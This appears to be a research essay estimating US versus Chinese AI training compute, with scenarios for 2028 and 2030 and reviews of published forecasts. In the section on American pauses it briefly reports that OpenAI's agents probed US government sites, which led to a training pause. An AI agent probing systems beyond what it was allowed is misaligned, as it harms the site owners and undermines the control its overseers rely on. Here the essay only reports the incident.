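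A Chinese developer could also combine sites. The Horinger site and VNET's Ulanqab campus are both in Inner Mongolia and probably use mostly 910Cs. Together they have about 204,000 H100e, enough for 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 20% efficiency. The ratio against Colossus 2 would be about 10. If VNET's campus grows to 388,000 H100e in late 2027, as Epoch AI projects, it could perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its own, slightly more than Grok 4's training used. That run would come more than two years after Grok 4's release, and the owner would have to find enough chips and stop using them for anything else.

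### A Kimi K3-sized run on Ascend chips

A full Horinger run would use far more compute than a Chinese developer needs to train a competitive model. Cunningham puts Kimi K3's training run at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a run of that size in about 49 days. The range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and lost time. Finishing in 90 days would take about 27,000 chips, and finishing in 30 days about 81,000. He thinks 50,000 Nvidia GB300s could complete the same run in around five days.

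The 49 days fits a chip that performs 500 trillion FLOP/s, half the 950DT's 8-bit peak, with 30% utilisation and 75% uptime:

2.4 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ × 0.30 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3 million seconds, or 49 days

The estimate therefore seems to allow for training in 16 bits. A developer who could train in 8 bits at the same utilisation would need only about 25 days. The slow end of the range fits 40% uptime and about 19% utilisation, the utilisation Huawei's engineers got from Pangu Ultra MoE before they tuned it.

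Huawei should be able to supply 27,000 chips easily, since that is less than a tenth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. But the final run may use a fifth or less of the total compute needed to develop a model like Kimi K3. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. He also expects the developer would have to design the model around the limits of Huawei's memory, network and software.

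DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would have 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. At Cunningham's rate, these chips could repeat Kimi K3's run in about 15 days, or perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, if DeepSeek used them for training instead of running models.

A training run on Chinese chips at the scale of Kimi K3 would be important for China's independence from Nvidia, but it would not change the ratio, because Moonshot has already completed a run of that size on Nvidia chips.

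### Three scenarios for 2028 and 2030

How much further China could narrow the ratio depends on how many chips it has and how many of them one developer can use. The scenarios below are illustrations, not forecasts. For China, they count only chips inside the country, and they assume 90-day training runs in both countries.

China would have about 5 million H100e by mid-2028, up from 3.2 million at the end of 2026, if it adds about 1 million in 2027 and 1.9 million over the whole of 2028. The 1.9 million includes the roughly 1 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and another half a million from Huawei chips with slower memory. The rest comes from other Chinese designers, which are assumed to make a fifth of the national total. If production then doubles every year, China would have about 14 million H100e by mid-2030.

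In the low case, production averages about half a million H100e a year until mid-2028 and 1.5 million a year afterwards. In the high case, it averages 2.2 million a year until mid-2028 and then rises to the level in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million.

The scenarios assume that the largest American run uses 5 million H100e in 2028 and doubles in size each year after that, to 20 million in 2030. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power. At Colossus 2's present efficiency, that much power would support 2.7 million H100e. With two more years of 40% annual improvement in compute per watt, it would support about 5 million.

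| Input | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in China (H100e) | 5 million (4–6.5 million) | 14 million (7–22 million) |
| Chinese delivered efficiency | 20% (15–30%) | 20% (15–30%) |
| Compute in the largest American run (H100e) | 5 million | 20 million |
| American delivered efficiency | 36% | 36% |
| Largest American run (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |

The three scenarios differ only in China's concentration share. In the dispersed scenario, the largest run uses 2.5% of the country's compute, the share that Horinger has now. In the second, one developer has a dominant cluster with 10%, slightly more than the 8% VNET's campus would have at its projected size. In the third, the state pools 40% for a single run. All the 910Cs in China made up only 27% of the country's compute at the end of 2025, so pooling 40% would probably mean combining several types of chip or directing most new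 production to one project.

The ranges in the next table combine the low values for Chinese compute and efficiency with each other, and likewise the high values.

| Scenario | Chinese run in 2028 (FLOP) | Ratio in 2028 | Chinese run in 2030 (FLOP) | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed (2.5%) | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 72 (37–120) | 5.4 × 10²⁶ | 103 (44–270) |
| One dominant cluster (10%) | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 18 (9–30) | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 26 (11–69) |
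| State pooling (40%) | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 (2.3–7.5) | 8.6 × 10²⁷ | 6.4 (2.7–17) |

Without more concentration, the ratio gets much worse for China because American sites are growing faster. The dispersed run of 2028 would be about eight times the size of Kimi K3's, by Cunningham's figure, which is close to the growth rate of the largest Chinese runs since 2021. A dominant cluster would keep the ratio roughly where it is today. State pooling would cut it to about a fifth of today's level, but the pooled run of 2028 would be no larger than what Colossus 2 could already perform in 2026.

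The ratios rise between 2028 and 2030 because the American run quadruples while China's compute grows less than threefold. This assumes that American sites keep doubling, which is far from certain. If the American run stayed at 5 million H100e until 2030, the ratio would be about 6 with a dominant Chinese cluster and 1.6 with state pooling.

### Memory, foreign chips and utilisation

Concentration has the largest effect of any Chinese input, because raising it from 2.5% to 40% makes the run 16 times as large. The other inputs matter less, and their importance changes over time. The next table shows the effect of changing each of them separately in the scenario with a dominant cluster, where the ratio is 18 in 2028 and 26 in 2030 before any change.

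| Change | Ratio in 2028 | Ratio in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Low chip production | 23 | 51 |
| High chip production | 14 | 16 |
| Delivered efficiency of 15% | 24 | 34 |
| Delivered efficiency of 30% | 12 | 17 |
| Run on 750,000 Nvidia H200s instead of Ascends | 7 | 27 |

Foreign chips would make the most difference in 2028. The last row uses McGuire's scenario, in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in one year, and assumes that one company gets a quarter of them. That company would have 1.5 times the peak speed of the dominant Ascend cluster, and its chips would also use a larger share of that speed in training. By 2030 the same H200s would be no better than the Ascend cluster, so China would need to keep buying foreign chips to maintain the advantage.

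Memory supply matters most in 2030, because it largely determines how many chips China can make by then. The ratio differs by a factor of about three between the low and high production cases, compared with a factor of two for efficiency. Smuggled memory could narrow the ratio sooner. In Epoch AI's extreme smuggling case, which it considers implausible, Huawei makes about 11 million H100e in 2028. If half of that were produced by mid-2028, China's compute would roughly double and the ratio would fall to about 9.

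Even if better software made Ascend clusters as efficient as Nvidia ones, the ratio in 2028 would fall only from 18 to 10.

If a Chinese run lasted nine months and the American run three, every ratio in the table would fall to a third, but the Chinese chips would be unavailable for other work for three times as long as in a three-month run.

### American pooling and pauses

If the American government also pooled chips, it would cancel most of China's gain from pooling. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) describes a national project that takes over private AI compute and spends about the same share of GDP as the atomic bomb or Apollo programmes did at their peak. Apollo's peak of 0.8% of GDP would be about $244 billion a year today.

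They calculated the project's compute in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years on chips at 2025 prices, with some improvement each year, would pay for a 100-day run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They also extended the growth of Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027. Their headline figure is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, around 500 times the largest run they knew of. This assumes 8-bit training, which doubles the total compared with 16-bit training.

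On the same assumptions as the scenarios above, 27 million H100e would perform 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days. With a US run of that size, the ratio would be 24 instead of 4.5 if China pooled 40% of its compute in 2028. Berg and Ho think that putting American compute under one organisation would make the largest project four to five times as large, even without extra spending.

A lack of electricity probably wouldn't prevent the project. Berg and Ho estimate it would need 7.4 gigawatts on one site. American companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

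Preparing the run might be harder, because a jump this large would need many test runs first. A war over Taiwan might prompt the government to start such a project, but it could also cut off the project's supply of chips. Berg and Ho don't predict that the project will happen. The United States needs such a project less than China does, since a single American company can already build a very large cluster.

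Even without pooling, the largest American site could be much larger or smaller than the 5 million H100e assumed for 2028. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued from Colossus 2, the largest site would have about 12 million H100e in mid-2028, which would raise the ratio to a dominant Chinese cluster from 18 to 43. If instead Fairwater were no more efficient than Colossus 2 is now, the ratio would be about 10. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, written before Colossus 2 reached its present size, projected that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100e.

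American developers can also choose to train less. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer.

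Delaying the largest American run by a few weeks would barely affect the ratio. At the historical growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, a six-month delay would halve the ratio, and a year's delay would cut it to about a quarter. But one company's pause matters only if no other company has a run of similar size. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site has passed between Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta since 2024, so several companies could take the lead. Companies would also keep installing chips during a pause, so the first run afterwards could be larger than the postponed one.

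### Forecasts that expect a closer contest

Some published forecasts expect a smaller gap than the scenarios do. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, AI systems begin to automate AI research within a few years. *Why America Wins*, a later article by the same group, explains why China stays three to six months behind in that scenario.

The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. The US share was divided among many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total and OpenAI 5–10%, while DeepSeek had barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts concentrating its compute in 2026 and brings together 10% of the world's total in one national project. The leading American company has 15–20%, only 1.5 to 2 times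 as much.

The group considers these assumptions favourable to China. They require weak enforcement of US export controls, almost complete pooling in China by 2027 and hardly any in the United States. If any of them is wrong, the American lead grows.

The scenario's figures come from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which projected that the world's AI compute would grow from about 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. China would have about 13% of that compute and devote 90% of its share to developing advanced general-purpose AI, or about 12% of the world total. If OpenAI were the leading American company, it would have 20% of the world total.

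Dean's forecast of total compute has held up well. He expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported more than 15 million in January 2026. He expected 40 million by the end of 2026, when the world probably had at least 44 million.

His assumption about China looks less accurate. A project with 10% of the world's compute would have needed about 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2026. That is slightly more than all the compute China had, which was about 3.2 million at home plus roughly another million that Chinese companies rented abroad, if that number hadn't changed since 2025. By the end of 2027 the project would need 10 million, more than twice what China would have at home in the middle case above. Dean expected Chinese production to grow quickly, but a shortage of high-bandwidth memory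 has held it back. There is also no sign that China has begun the pooling that the AI Futures Project expected to start in 2026.

Both forecasts also measure compute by peak speed. If a Chinese project averaged 20% of its chips' peak speed in training and an American project averaged 36%, an American advantage of 1.5 to 2 times would become 2.7 to 3.6 times.

A project also uses only part of its compute for its largest run. Dean expected the leading American company to use only 20% of its compute for training by the end of 2027, because experiments and generating training data would take up more. If a Chinese project with half as much compute used 40% for training, both would use the same amount for training. China could therefore match the largest American run while having far less compute for research, and the ratio between the largest runs would make China look closer than it was.

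Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible outcomes that depend mainly on American policy. In one, the US government stops chip smuggling, limits Chinese use of data centres abroad and prevents Chinese companies from distilling American models. As a result, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, the government leaves these routes open or loosens export controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

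Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and is arguing for stricter controls, so it has an interest in presenting the choice this sharply. But its compute estimates are similar to others. It cites a study that found the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter restrictions, close to the factor of 10 for the end of 2026.

A lead in months doesn't convert directly into a compute ratio, because better methods and distillation also help the country that is behind. As a rough guide, at the historical rate the largest runs grow 4-fold in 12 months and 18-fold in 24 months. The 24-month figure is about the same as the US-China ratio in 2028 if China has one dominant cluster.

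In Anthropic's second outcome, China nearly catches up by using American chips and copying American models, even though its own chip production remains weak. This is compatible with the low projections for Huawei and does not support the idea that clusters of Ascends would close the gap. Events since May have moved closer to Anthropic's first outcome because BIS has restricted remote access and Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, although enforcement has hardly been tested.

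### Whether China could overtake after 2030

Even people who expect an American lead in 2027 often think China's position will be stronger in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks that with mediocre enforcement of export controls, China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. It thinks strict controls on equipment and components could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

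In an online discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one commenter defending the *AI 2027* compute forecast said China had a "very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI capability after 2030. He expected China to be well behind in 2027, but thought that by the 2030s it might have learned to make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, while the United States might run short of electricity.

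The argument about electricity is plausible, because China is adding generating capacity much faster than the US. The argument about lithography depends on a difficult technology arriving on time. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines advanced enough to replace the banned ones probably won't appear until after 2030. Even once a machine works, it will take more time to set up a factory that makes millions of chips. Huawei hopes that stacking processor dies will let it match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies sooner.

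China would also start far behind. If Huawei made 15 million H100e in 2030, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range, and Nvidia made 100 million, about what Epoch AI expects for 2028, Nvidia's output would be nearly seven times as large. With its output doubling every year after that, Huawei would overtake Nvidia in 2033 if Nvidia's output stayed flat, or in 2037 if Nvidia's grew by half each year. China's total stock of chips would take longer to catch up because the United States would have many more from earlier years.

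The largest Chinese run could overtake the largest American one sooner than that if China concentrated its chips and American developers did not. If Huawei produced 15 million H100e in 2030, that year's output would be three-quarters of the 20 million assumed for the largest American run. A 90-day run on all of it at 20% efficiency would perform 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the largest American run would be 2.4 times as large. Huawei would have to send every chip it made that year to one developer.
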